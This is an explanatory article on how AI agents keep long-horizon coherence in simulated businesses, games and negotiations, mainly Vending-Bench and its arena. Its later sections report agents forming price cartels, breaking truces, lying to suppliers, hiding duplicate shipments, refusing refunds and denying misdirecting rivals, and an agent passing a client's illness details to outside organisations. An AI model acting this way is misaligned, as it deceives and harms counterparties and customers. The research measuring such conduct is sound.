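# Long-horizon coherence of AI agents in simulated businesses, games and negotiations

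## Long-horizon coherence and how it is tested

Long-horizon coherence means pursuing one goal sensibly over very many steps, while staying consistent with what has already happened. Researchers use the term mostly for AI agents, which are language models that run in a loop of choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again. To test coherence, researchers give an agent a long task, such as running a simulated shop, playing a strategy game or negotiating, and check whether it is still doing the job hundreds or thousands of steps later.

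Long-horizon coherence differs from skill at single steps. A shopkeeper may be good at writing to suppliers, checking deliveries, pricing cans of cola and counting the till, but still forget on Wednesday that he ordered sixty cans on Monday, and order sixty more. By Friday, his rent money is tied up in unsold cola. An examiner who tested him on each task separately would have passed him every time, since Wednesday's order was a mistake only because of Monday's.

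Published definitions of coherence differ slightly. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a test built around a simulated startup, defines it as staying aligned with a goal, retaining crucial facts from the past and avoiding collapse into repetitive or hallucinated behaviour. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, defines it as keeping actions consistent with "a single evolving representation of the goal and the plan toward it". Because this representation can evolve, a shopkeeper who stops stocking cola because nobody buys it is still coherent. An agent that sends the same useless email every morning contradicts nothing, so only the *YC-Bench* definition clearly counts it as a failure. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) uses the term differently, to mean that a model's chained predictions about its environment stay usable as the chain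 gets longer.

An agent can be skilled at single steps without staying coherent over a long task. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to keep working until an external checker had confirmed a set number of distinct valid items. The agents made many plausible individual tool calls but still failed to reach the count. Their failures included submitting duplicates and claiming to have finished when the work was incomplete.

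### One simulated day

A model on its own only produces text. Software called the harness turns that text into actions. It supplies the model's tools, memory, instructions and view of the environment, and feeds each result back to the model. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a test in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine, uses a deliberately basic harness, so the parts are easy to see in a simulated day.

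In the morning the harness sends the agent an observation, a message listing what customers bought and whether any email has arrived. The model replies with a tool call, such as a request for the stock in storage. The harness runs it, moves the simulated clock forward by five minutes to five hours depending on the tool, and adds the result to the running text. The cola is low, so the model emails a wholesaler with the items, the quantities, a delivery address and an account number to charge. The model can't operate the machine directly, so it instructs a sub-agent, a second program that stands in for a person at the machine, to restock from storage and collect the cash. Then it writes itself a note that sixty cans are on the way and calls the tool that ends the day.

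The agent needs the note because its context window, the text a model can take in at one step, is limited. In long runs the harness has to cut or summarise older text. Backlund and Petersson mostly gave the model the latest 30,000 tokens of history (a token is a word or a piece of one). Some weeks into the simulation, the early emails drop out of the context window, and the supplier's address or the agreed price may be lost with them. To keep such details, the agent can use external memory, which consists of notes, databases or reminders that it can write and read back later.

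An agent also has to use that memory well, and harnesses differ in how much they help. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model in the 2025 test, wrote a long summary of each day and never retrieved any of it, though Backlund and Petersson suspect that writing the summaries may have helped its reasoning. In the startup simulation, the harness keeps only the last 20 turns but adds the agent's notes to its instructions at every turn, so the agent only has to decide what to write. He et al. found that note-taking was the strongest predictor of success in this simulation, but this is a correlation, and better models may simply take better notes.

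A large context window does not solve the problems of long-horizon coherence. Chen and colleagues separate three properties that people often confuse: the number of steps a task needs, the amount of text a model can attend to at once, and whether information persists in the system. A harness that summarises well can keep a model with a short window working through a very long task. Even a very large window provides no lasting memory if every session starts blank.

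A test score therefore measures a model together with its harness, the software around it. When Cai and colleagues used a controller that tracked the remaining backlog, agents succeeded in 25–50% of cases in settings where standard controllers completed none. According to Chen and colleagues, measuring how much long-run ability comes from the model and how much from the harness is still an open problem.

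### Where the concern came from

The idea that a lack of coherence was holding AI back took shape in 2024. People usually trace it to a May 2024 interview with John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who then led the company's post-training team, which turns raw text predictors into assistants. Backlund and Petersson credit him with speculating that long-term coherence was what very clever models lacked to become digital co-workers.

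In *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, the interviewer, podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, makes most of the case that models may be as smart as the smartest people token by token, yet can work coherently for only about five minutes. Schulman partly agreed. He said that models of the time might "just get stuck and get lost", that most training data covered single steps, and that training on longer projects would make models a lot better. But he also said that they had "various weaknesses besides long-term coherence", and he did not expect better coherence alone to solve everything.

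The other early evidence came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Backlund and Petersson report that METR found language models gained far less than humans did from a larger time budget. But that study used hard AI research tasks, so a model that stopped improving might have lost coherence or might just have reached the limit of its ability. This is why Backlund and Petersson had models run a simulated vending machine business. If every subtask is easy, a run that fails after two months probably didn't fail for lack of skill at the subtasks.

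Both observations describe the models of 2024 and no longer hold. Coding agents now work unattended for hours. On the leaderboard of *Vending-Bench 2*, the successor test from Backlund and Petersson's company, Andon Labs, GPT-6 Astra turns a starting balance of $500 into an average of about $15,500 over a simulated year.

### Why safety researchers care

Running a business requires the ability to earn money and carry out a plan. Backlund and Petersson point out that an AI system would also need to acquire capital and manage resources in many hypothetical scenarios in which it becomes dangerous. An agent that loses track of its purpose after a few hundred steps would be bad at sabotage as well as at running a shop, so a rising score on a business test suggests growing ability at both. Developers may also train their models to do well on these tests, and so advance the ability the tests were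 meant to monitor. Backlund and Petersson accept this risk because they argue that without measurement nobody will be ready when the ability arrives.

In the 2024 interview, Schulman thought that an open-ended goal such as "make money" might lead a model to behave badly as a means to that end, though he found it hard to see why a model asked to write an app would want to take over the world first. Milder misbehaviour has since appeared in simulations. In the conference talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) described agents that fixed prices with competitors and invented rival offers to bargain suppliers down, although nobody had prompted them to collude or deceive. The behaviour varies by model. In *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs tested three newer models and found that all of them deceived suppliers but none colluded.

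It isn't clear how far such conduct would carry over to real businesses. In one of Petersson's examples, a model considered withholding a refund because the customer was simulated and so could not be harmed.

### Three meanings of "long"

The length of a run can be measured in simulated time, in steps or tokens, or in human working time, and the same task can give very different figures on the three scales. The one person who took Backlund and Petersson's test got through 67 simulated days in five hours. The models had up to 2,000 messages per run, which took o3-mini, a small OpenAI model, as far as day 222. Most runs used about 25 million tokens, many of them from rereading the same history at every step.

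Simulated time is the easiest of these to inflate, because the designer decides how fast the clock runs. A year in the startup simulation takes hundreds of turns, and a year in Vending-Bench 2 takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Step counts are a better measure of what the agent did, but people count steps differently. Petersson's slides for *AI Engineer World's Fair 2026* list Vending-Bench 2 at 2,000 turns and the other benchmarks at 175 or fewer. He told the audience that Claude had generated the graph and that he had not looked at every benchmark, so the gap is approximate.

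A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. So an agent that keeps a shop going for a simulated year has not shown a time horizon of a year, or anything close to it.

### Drift, derailment and loops

Drift is a gradual movement away from the assigned goal or from a strategy that was working. It is hard to spot because each step can look fine on its own. In its most profitable run in the 2025 test, o3-mini had stretches when it only waited for the next day, without restocking the machine or writing to suppliers. The leading models of 2026 seem to have overcome this weakness. Andon Labs reports that its top scorers use tools at a steady rate for the whole simulated year.

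A derailment is a sudden turn, usually after the agent misreads an event, into activity that no longer serves its goal. In the typical case that Backlund and Petersson describe, the agent received an email with an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, it assumed the goods had already arrived and found none in storage. It then tried to solve a problem that did not exist instead of checking again later that day, as a person would have.

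A loop is the repetition of the same action or message without progress. Current models still seem to come close to this in an experiment by an independent safety specialist, published by the company Vals AI. *ИИ-агенты 15 дней добивались возврата $465 за билет* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, describes the experiment. The specialist asked six models to recover £350 for a cancelled train journey, a week after the deadline for claims. Another AI model wrote the replies from companies and officials. Grok 4.7 sent 187 messages in 15 days, 50 of them to the office of one member of parliament. Muse Spark 1.3 sent 69 over twelve weeks, 54 of them to the bank. Claude Opus 5.5 stopped after eight. The specialist ran each model only once. The harness also prompted agents to carry on after they had finished, so some of this persistence came from the set-up.

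### Businesses, games and negotiations

Business simulations usually measure success in money. The original vending test used net worth, including unsold stock, while its successor uses only the bank balance at the end of the year, and the startup simulation uses the company's final funds. Money is a convenient measure because it combines the results of hundreds of decisions in one number and has no ceiling, but it reflects commercial skill as well as coherence. Petersson reported that Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse than Opus 4.7, and he linked the drop to Anthropic's statement that it had removed a part of training meant to develop business skills. If he is right, the lower score is weak evidence about whether the newer model could stay coherent, and one has to read the logs to find out.

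Games usually have a fixed goal or a winner, so the score measures whether the agent succeeds, how far it gets or how long it takes. According to *Agentic World Modeling*, open-world games, where players roam and build without a script, are the strongest existing tests of coherence because they require an agent to combine skills across hundreds of steps. In a recent success reported in Playground.ru's *Команда из четырех ИИ-агентов Gemini 4 Argon полностью прошла Minecraft*, four agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon killed the dragon, Minecraft's final boss, after 27 hours of play, or about 81 days in the game. Along the way they wrote and ran 2,783 short programs and died 605 times, which a score based only on killing the dragon would not show.

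Negotiation tests score the terms an agent obtains, or whether it gets a deal at all. They overlap with both of the other families of tests. Simulated shopkeepers have to haggle with suppliers, and in full-press Diplomacy, the board game played with unrestricted private messages between players, talk is the main way to win territory. The result depends on the other side as well as on the agent, so a failed negotiation is hard to interpret. In the refund experiment, the bank received 152 messages from the six agents and opened no disputes, so all six did equally badly on the terms obtained. But their conduct differed, according to the logs. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, had passed details of illness from the client's mailbox to five organisations.

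## Vending-Bench: a simulated vending machine run for months

Backlund and Petersson released Vending-Bench in February 2025. They had been writing tests of dangerous capabilities and wanted one for the ability to gather resources over a long period. They also considered purely digital businesses. In *Autonomous Organizations*, a podcast interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Backlund explained that a new online shop may get no visitors, whereas people walk past a vending machine however badly it is run. So even a weak agent gets some sales to learn from. Backlund thought any adult could do the job. According to *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a later test built around online shops, Vending-Bench started the line of business simulations.

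### The set-up

The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine's location. It has to find its own suppliers on the internet, and another language model writes their replies. That model's instructions are little more than "you are a supplier of this product" and include nothing about cheating or driving a hard bargain. Customers exist only as sales figures, so they never write to the agent.

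Backlund and Petersson gave the physical work to a sub-agent because they already planned to run a real vending machine, where a person would do that work.

The model runs in a standard agent loop. If it replies without calling a tool, the harness sends a fixed reminder to continue the mission by using its tools. A run lasts at most 2,000 messages, a limit the agent isn't told about. Each model gets five runs.

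Since the harness keeps only the latest 30,000 tokens of history, the agent also has three memory tools. The scratchpad holds free-form notes. The key-value store returns the entry for an exact label, so "cola supplier" might return an email address. The vector database returns the notes closest in meaning to a query, even if the wording differs. Backlund told The Cognitive Revolution that the models of the time made unimpressive use of the key-value store and the database.

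### How the simulation calculates a sale

A language model generated a price elasticity for each product, a number that relates a change in price to a change in sales. A linear formula then predicts how many people will buy at the agent's price. The simulation adjusts the result for the weather and the day of the week, and adds some randomness.

As an invented example, suppose cola normally costs $2 and sells ten cans a day at that price, with an elasticity of 2.5, so a 1% rise in price cuts sales by 2.5%. If the agent charges $2.20, which is 10% more, expected sales fall by 25%, to 7.5 cans. On a Saturday, the weekend adjustment multiplies that by 1.2, which gives nine cans. The random term may then raise or lower the figure slightly, and if the machine holds only six cans, it sells six.

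Suppose also that the agent pays $1 a can. Selling nine cans at $2.20 makes a profit of $10.80, but at $2 it would have sold twelve and made $12. The agent sees only that nine cans sold. To find out that $2.20 is too much, it has to try several prices on comparable days and keep track of the results. This is easy on any one day, but it only works if the agent is still running the same experiment two weeks later.

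An elasticity of 2.5 is at least plausible. In *AutoVend*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use values between 2.4 and 3.5 for a simulated network of 20 machines. They built most of their demand model from a vending company's sales records, but they chose the elasticities themselves and did not check them against data.

### Results from early 2025

Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,217.93, and its worst run ended at $476. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged $906.86. The one human who took the test ended with $844.05, more than any of the other seven models averaged. These results come from an older generation of models. In Latent Space's *Reality*, a 2026 podcast interview, Backlund and Petersson said that the models of early 2025 "crashed out earlier" and that current ones survive the full year of the successor test every time.

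The runs behind these averages were very uneven. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash succeeded in one run but failed in four others within a few days, without selling anything. GPT-4o mini sold more items than the human but priced them too low, and it stopped trading around day 100. Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's small model, sold almost nothing, even though it divided its time between notes and the sub-agent much as Sonnet did. Sonnet did very well in its good runs and identified, for instance, that sales were better on certain days, which the human missed.

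Net worth is a generous way to score these runs, because it counts unsold goods at the wholesale price. If an agent spends $400 of its initial $500 on crisps and never puts any in the machine, its net worth is still about $500 minus the daily fees, the same as if it had kept the cash. Yet most of its money is tied up in goods that it may never sell. Shi and colleagues also count stock at cost, but their goods expire after 30 or 90 days and then drop out of the total.

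### From a late delivery to the FBI

The best-known run is the shortest of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's five. It began with a common mistake, in which the agent misread the delivery date and tried to restock in the morning, before the goods had arrived. The sub-agent reported an error.

The agent decided that the business had failed and declared it closed. Petersson says it wanted to save its remaining money. But the simulation had no way to close a business, so it charged the $2 fee as usual. Because the agent considered the business closed as of 15 February, any later charge looked to it like theft.

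By message 311 the agent was sending "All Departments" emergency emails about unauthorised fees. By message 359 it was reporting an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime" to the FBI. It got no reply because Backlund and Petersson had not included the FBI in the simulation. When the harness sent its usual reminder to continue the mission, the agent refused, saying that the business was dead and the case now belonged to the police. Its later replies called the business "metaphysically impossible", and the last one, message 1,076, was empty.

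Apart from the first mistake, the agent's behavior is oddly consistent. If the business had closed, the fees would have been improper and reporting them would have made some sense. At every step, the agent also reread its own declarations alongside each new charge, and a host of the Latent Space podcast suggested that this repetition made things worse. An agent can therefore stay consistent with everything it has written and still be useless, if something it wrote was false and it never checked.

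The run in which the agent wrote to the FBI was probably also the one that scored $476, since that is what remains of $500 after twelve daily fees, and the agent listed the same figure in its "crime statistics" as the money under attack. If so, the score hardly reflects how badly the run went, because only tool calls move the simulated clock forward, and an agent that stops acting also stops paying fees. According to Petersson, Claude Sonnet 4, released later in 2025, had no such breakdowns, yet its worst run ended lower, at $444.

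### The same mistake in other models

Most of the other failures that Backlund and Petersson describe also began with a misread delivery, but the models reacted to it differently.

In its worst run, o3-mini treated goods in transit as delivered and searched for someone who could resolve the issue. Later it began writing its tool calls as ordinary sentences. For example, it wrote that it was advancing to the next day but did not call the tool that does so, and the harness sent reminders to use the tools. This went on for about 1,300 messages, until the run ended. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave up with about half of its starting balance left, writing that it was down to its last few dollars and "hoping for a miracle".

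The goods arrived after Haiku's only inventory check, so Haiku wrongly concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It emailed him every day threatening legal action, first giving him 30 days to respond and eventually one second. By then it was demanding $30,926.50, made up of a $272.50 refund for the goods, $154 for 77 days of location fees and $30,500 for the destruction of its business.

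One run of Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered. At message 245 the agent declared that the business had failed, and it did nothing useful for more than 700 messages, at one point begging for something to do and offering to search for cat videos. Then it began to write about itself in the third person, as a character in a story. The character reluctantly checked its inbox and found an email it had seen before. This time the agent noticed that the email had arrived after the failed attempt to restock, which it could have worked out hundreds of messages earlier. It sent the sub-agent back to the machine and made some sales.

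Not every failure fits the pattern. In Sonnet's second-shortest run, the agent hadn't understood how to stock the machine and blamed its poor sales on a bad location, so it looked into permits for a new spot and tried to get a tax number. Still, the same quirk of timing triggered so many failures that the test is open to doubt, since models could fail for reasons that have little to do with month-long coherence. In the test's defence, a person would have recovered within a day. The traces show most clearly that the models of early 2025 were bad at recovering from a small false belief.

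### Was it memory?

An agent might forget its orders and misjudge its bank balance because old text has dropped out of its context window, or because it handles long inputs badly even when the facts are still in them. Backlund and Petersson mainly tested the second explanation. They reasoned that if length was the problem, performance should get worse while the window was still filling up, so they compared the day each model stopped selling with the day its window became full.

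| Model | Mean day sales stopped | Mean day memory was full | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 102 | 51 | +51 |
| o3-mini | 86 | 52 | +34 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71 | 57 | +14 |
| GPT-4o | 65 | 50 | +15 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50 | 47 | +3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 | 33 | +2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 25 | 111 | −86 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15 | 9 | +6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8 | 32 | −24 |

Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its memory was full, while Haiku stopped 24 days before its memory filled. The correlation between when memory filled and when sales stopped is only 0.167. Backlund and Petersson concluded that growing input length can't be the only cause of the decline.

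That modest conclusion holds up, but the correlation is weak support for it because it comes from nine averages and depends heavily on one of them. Without Gemini 2.0 Pro, the correlation across the other eight models is about 0.81. This doesn't do much to support the memory explanation either, because the two columns would tend to rise together anyway. A model that uses few tokens per simulated day takes more days to fill its memory and also gets through more days before anything goes wrong. The averages can also mislead, as with Gemini 1.5 Flash, whose mean of 15 days combines four runs that failed almost at once with one that kept going.

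Haiku's numbers are better evidence against lost text as the cause. On average it stopped selling before any text had dropped out of its window, so lost text can't explain most of its failures. This explanation is harder to rule out for Sonnet, because once the window is full, some text drops out every day, and an agent could lose a supplier's address on day 52 or on day 102. The 51-day gap shows that filling the window did not itself trigger the failure, but it doesn't rule out gradual forgetting.

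Backlund and Petersson also varied the size of the memory, giving GPT-4o mini 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens of history. The agents with more memory did worse, though they used their memory tools about as often as the others. This is some evidence against the forgetting explanation, since an agent with 10,000 tokens loses its old text much sooner. It fits the idea that long inputs hurt performance, at least in this one small model. Because the history was capped at 60,000 tokens, the experiment can't show what happens at the much longer inputs that the models could accept, which ranged from 100,000 to 2 million tokens.

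The claim in the 2025 study's abstract that the breakdowns "do not stem from memory limits" is stronger than these data support. Backlund seems to have moved away from it. In 2026, he told Latent Space that the main lesson of the first test was that very full context windows "crashed the models, sort of". He added that AI companies were not yet training their models for long contexts at the time.

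### Taking away the pressure

Backlund and Petersson also tested whether the agents failed because the daily fee drained their money, again with GPT-4o mini and five runs per setting. They compared items sold rather than net worth, because changing the fee directly changes net worth. The agent could not keep up with a fee of $5 a day, and every run ended before day 100. But removing the fee did not raise sales. Without it, the agent seemed to get stuck in a loop of waiting for the next day and did not try to sell.

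The starting balance made some difference. With $100, the agent sold far fewer items because it had little time to place an order before the fees used up its money. With $2,500, it still did not trade well. It sold slightly more items, but the runs varied too much for a firm conclusion.

### How much weight the results can bear

Five runs per model are too few to estimate precisely how often a model breaks down. A model that breaks down in 20% of runs would still complete five runs without a breakdown about a third of the time. By mid-2025, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had each made a profit in all five of their runs, which Petersson took as a sign that they were more reliable. He may well have been right, but five profitable runs can't rule out a substantial failure rate.

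The human baseline is a single run by one person. That person thought they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt however often they played, which is plausible but untested. They also had less time to earn, because they stopped after 67 days while Sonnet sold until day 102 on average. This doesn't explain the whole gap, because the human made about $5 a day and Sonnet made about $17 a day until its sales stopped.

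The cap on messages distorts comparisons between models as well. An agent that does less per day gets more days out of its 2,000 messages, so it can sell more. Grok 4 did this and, by Petersson's estimate, completed perhaps three times as many days in its best runs. Its earnings per day were much closer to the human's. Petersson agreed that profit per day might be the more interesting figure, since nobody had told the agents about the cap.

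The suppliers were easier to deal with than real ones, because they had no instructions to overcharge or deceive. *E-Commerce Bench* notes that their replies also vary from run to run because a language model writes them, so part of the spread between runs may come from the suppliers rather than the agent. The customers follow a formula that a model may partly know from its training data (for example, that people buy more cold drinks when it is hot), so a sensible pricing decision doesn't prove that the agent learned anything from its own sales. Petersson suggested testing this by making the economy absurd, with $20 Snickers bars that outsell $1 colas, and seeing whether agents adapt, but he and Backlund had not tried it.

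The 2025 results also lack a comparison with a simple program. Backlund said that a fixed algorithm could run the machine reasonably well by reordering whatever sells, but nobody knows whether Sonnet's $2,217.93 would have beaten it. Shi and colleagues did include such a program in their 20-machine simulation, and it outperformed four of the five recent models they tested. Outsiders can't easily run the same check on Vending-Bench because, according to Shi and colleagues, it is not open source.

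Andon Labs addressed some of these limits in Vending-Bench 2, which runs for a fixed simulated period and adds dishonest suppliers.

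## Vending-Bench 2 and its arena: a simulated year with dishonest suppliers and rival agents

Andon Labs released Vending-Bench 2 in November 2025, using what it had learned from running real vending machines to make the simulation messier. Some suppliers now try to exploit the agent by quoting unreasonable prices or by bait-and-switch, attracting a buyer with one offer and then supplying a worse one. Even honest suppliers bargain hard. Deliveries arrive late or fail, trusted suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. Andon Labs also gave the agent better tools for taking notes and setting reminders.

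In the 2025 test, an agent that found a decent wholesaler could do well by reordering whatever sold. In the new one, an agent that does this may pay a company that has closed. To stay coherent, the agent has to keep its goal fixed while revising its plan, and remember for months which suppliers cheated it.

The agent's instructions state that only the final bank balance counts, so a sensible agent runs down its stock in the last weeks. Every model plays the same simulated year, which removes the advantage that slow-acting agents had under the 2025 message cap. A run ends early only if the agent fails to pay the daily fee for more than ten days in a row.

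### How much text a run takes

Andon Labs states that a model averages "60-100 million tokens in output" over the 3,000 to 6,000 messages of a full year, which is hard to reconcile with the company's own cost figures. In its September 2026 post, Andon Labs puts the API fees for a year with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol at $104. Even if OpenAI charged nothing for input tokens, 60 million output tokens for $104 would come to $1.73 per million. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing* (2026) gives Google's introductory price for another frontier model as $10 per million output tokens, which would make 60 million cost $600.

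The stated range probably counts all the tokens a model processes, including reread history. A typical 2025 run used 25 million tokens over at most 2,000 messages, or at least 12,500 per message. At that rate, a full year would take about 38 to 75 million tokens, which overlaps with the stated range. Alternatively, the range may describe older models, and GPT-6 Sol may write much less.

### Scores since November 2025

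| Date | Leading model | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | $5,478 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 |
| By May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 |

The latest result comes from *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report on the leaderboard by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Google built Gemini 4 Carbon for software engineering and cybersecurity, and has so far limited access to selected security teams. GPT-6 Sol, which Andon Labs tested in September, averaged $14,428, or 93% of Astra's score. A year with Astra costs $810, and a year with Sol costs about an eighth of that.

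Some of these changes of leader reflect gaps too small to mean much. Opus 5 beat Opus 4.7 by $245, but Andon Labs gives a margin of about $2,100 either way for Opus 5 and $1,200 for Opus 4.7. Carbon's lead of about $970 over Astra is also smaller than Astra's margin of $1,074. Astra's lead of more than $4,300 over Opus 5 is much more convincing.

Each average comes from only a few runs, and Andon Labs reports the number inconsistently. Its leaderboard lists five runs per model and its September post lists six, yet both show the same averages for Astra and Opus 5.

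Andon Labs fits a straight line through the record-setting models and finds that the best score rises by about $822 a month. The line fits closely, partly because a record can only go up. Scores within model families change less regularly. xAI's score rose from $35 with Grok 4.3 to $10,537 with Grok 4.7, but Claude Opus 5.5 made about $1,900 less than Opus 5.

Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach roughly $63,000 in the year, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Carbon's balance is about 26% of that. Epoch AI concludes that top models achieve only a small fraction of skilled-human performance, which is a little strong because the $63,000 is an estimate, not the result of a person playing the year. But if the estimate is roughly right, the best models are no longer limited by whether they can keep functioning for a year. They last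 the whole year but earn about $44 a day where $170 might be possible, so most of the gap probably comes from how well they trade.

### What good runs have in common

Andon Labs says that, besides using tools steadily, the top models tend to buy their products at good prices by negotiating persistently or finding better suppliers.

Steady tool use measures coherence almost directly, but good sourcing is mostly commercial skill. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, for example, trusted its suppliers too much. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* quotes Andon Labs on a run in which GPT-5.1 bought soda cans for $2.40 each. Opus 5.5 paid $1.35 for a soda in one run. If both sold at $2.50, GPT-5.1 would make 10 cents a can and Opus 5.5 would make $1.15, so GPT-5.1 could finish far behind even if it kept perfect records all year.

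Claude Opus 4.8 is harder to classify. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It often left its machine mostly empty. It also rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run and accumulated a dozen overlapping notes, including "endgame_plan" and "ENDGAME_PLAN".

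The result surprised Andon Labs, so it reran the model with less reasoning. Opus 4.8 did much better on the "High" setting than on "Max", though still worse than Opus 4.7. On "Max" it used about five times as many reasoning tokens, which filled its context window sooner, so the harness had to compact the history (replace old text with a summary) more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that the model remembered less as a result. If so, the extra reasoning at each step caused part of the low score on "Max" by weakening the agent's memory over the year.

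This doesn't seem to be a general rule. Claude Fable 5 scored about the same at every reasoning setting, well below Opus 4.7, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

### The arena

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run their own machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade goods and send money, but each agent's score depends only on its own balance. TechFeed, a Japanese technology news site, reports that in the July 2026 games the agents knew their rivals were AI systems but saw only human pseudonyms, so they could not tell which models they were facing. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that the agents could complain to management, but every complaint received the same automated reply and nobody intervened.

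Customers in the arena almost always choose the cheapest option. A price agreement is therefore very profitable for the agents as a group, but the first agent to break it gains even more.

GPT-5.6 Sol did this in a July game against Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On his blog, Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of the game. All three agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15, and promised that they would all sell out at a profit within a couple of days. The other two agreed, and Sol then cut its price to $2.14.

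To see why one cent is enough, suppose customers want 30 bottles a day. If all three agents charge $2.15, each sells ten bottles and makes a profit of $6.50. If Sol charges $2.14, it makes a cent less per bottle but may sell all 30, for a profit of $19.20. The others would then make nothing until they responded.

Sol finished the July games with an average of about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 at about $7,000 and Kimi K3 at about $3,200. TechRepublic's article confuses these balances with solo scores, attributing Opus 5's solo record of $11,182 to competitive play. Models earn less when they compete. In four games in September, GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530, Opus 5.5 $8,094 and Grok 4.7 $7,930, all less than they had earned alone. An arena balance also depends on the opponents, so a higher balance in September doesn't by itself show that a model is a better player.

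### Keeping to a policy for months

Sol's trick required little memory, because the breach immediately followed the agreement. Grok 4.7's behavior is better evidence of a lasting strategy. When suppliers mistakenly sent it the same shipment twice, it hid the fact and wrote in its notes that doing so was its policy. It can therefore treat a duplicate in October the same way as one in March. The policy is dishonest, but agents need to use external memory this way in long tasks.

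Opus 5.5 was also consistent, but in refusing to collude. It considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part. This is weaker evidence of long-run coherence, because a model whose training made it averse to cartels would refuse each time even if it had forgotten its earlier refusals.

Other models stated a rule and then abandoned it. Early in one run, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but it later considered proposing a price agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". Opus 5 recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but later proposed dividing up products or setting minimum prices. Grok's policy was in its notes, whereas a rule that an agent states only in passing can disappear along with the old text.

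Opus 5 also proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its arena games, and it broke eleven truces, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. Breaking truces made it a less reliable partner but not necessarily a less coherent agent, since its goal was only to make money. To judge its coherence, one would need to know whether it planned each breach or had lost track of what it had promised.

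### Telling a lie from a memory lapse

The same problem arises with false statements, because models often misremember prices. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window when it wrote the statement, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

In some cases, Opus 5.5 clearly misstated to suppliers what it had been paying. In the run where it paid $1.35 for a soda, it told a competing supplier thirteen steps later that it was paying $1.00, a discounted price it had asked its own supplier for but not received. The new supplier matched the invented price. In another run, on day 200, it made up a whole price list by multiplying its real prices by about 0.79, then said a previous distributor had charged it those prices "for months", though it had dealt with that distributor for about three weeks.

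This rule is sensible but probably misses some lies. If the true price has left the context window and the agent invents a better one without reasoning about it, Andon Labs would treat this as an honest mistake. That weakens the company's claim that GPT-6 Astra "never lied", but the claim is still striking because, by the same rule, all three models Andon Labs tested in September did lie.

The rule also applies to an older case from the arena. Claude Opus 4.6 deliberately sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied it several simulated months later. This would be an impressively sustained deception if the agent still had a record of what it had done, but the denial may have been sincere if the record was gone.

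### Do the best scores come from lying?

One objection to Vending-Bench 2 is that its score rewards a willingness to deceive as well as coherence and bargaining skill. The evidence for this is mixed.

A single lie can save an agent money. The website Claude World summarises a case in which Opus 4.6 got a 40% price cut by telling a supplier that it was a loyal customer buying more than 500 units a month exclusively from that supplier. It had in fact been ordering from others too.

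Refusing refunds seems to matter much less. Across six arena games, Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. The difference is about $108 a game, roughly 1.5% of Opus 5's final balance, and Sol still finished ahead.

If deception were the main source of profit, the most honest models should be near the bottom of the leaderboard. They are not all there:

| Model | Average solo balance | Conduct reported |
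|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it was not charged for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented quotes, proposed or joined cartels |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Deceptive and power-seeking business practices |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected collusion |
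| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices to suppliers |

According to Andon Labs, Astra earned more than any model in the table and did so without lying. Misconduct does not guarantee profit either. Fable 5 was the only model to start price collusion in its five arena games, yet it finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

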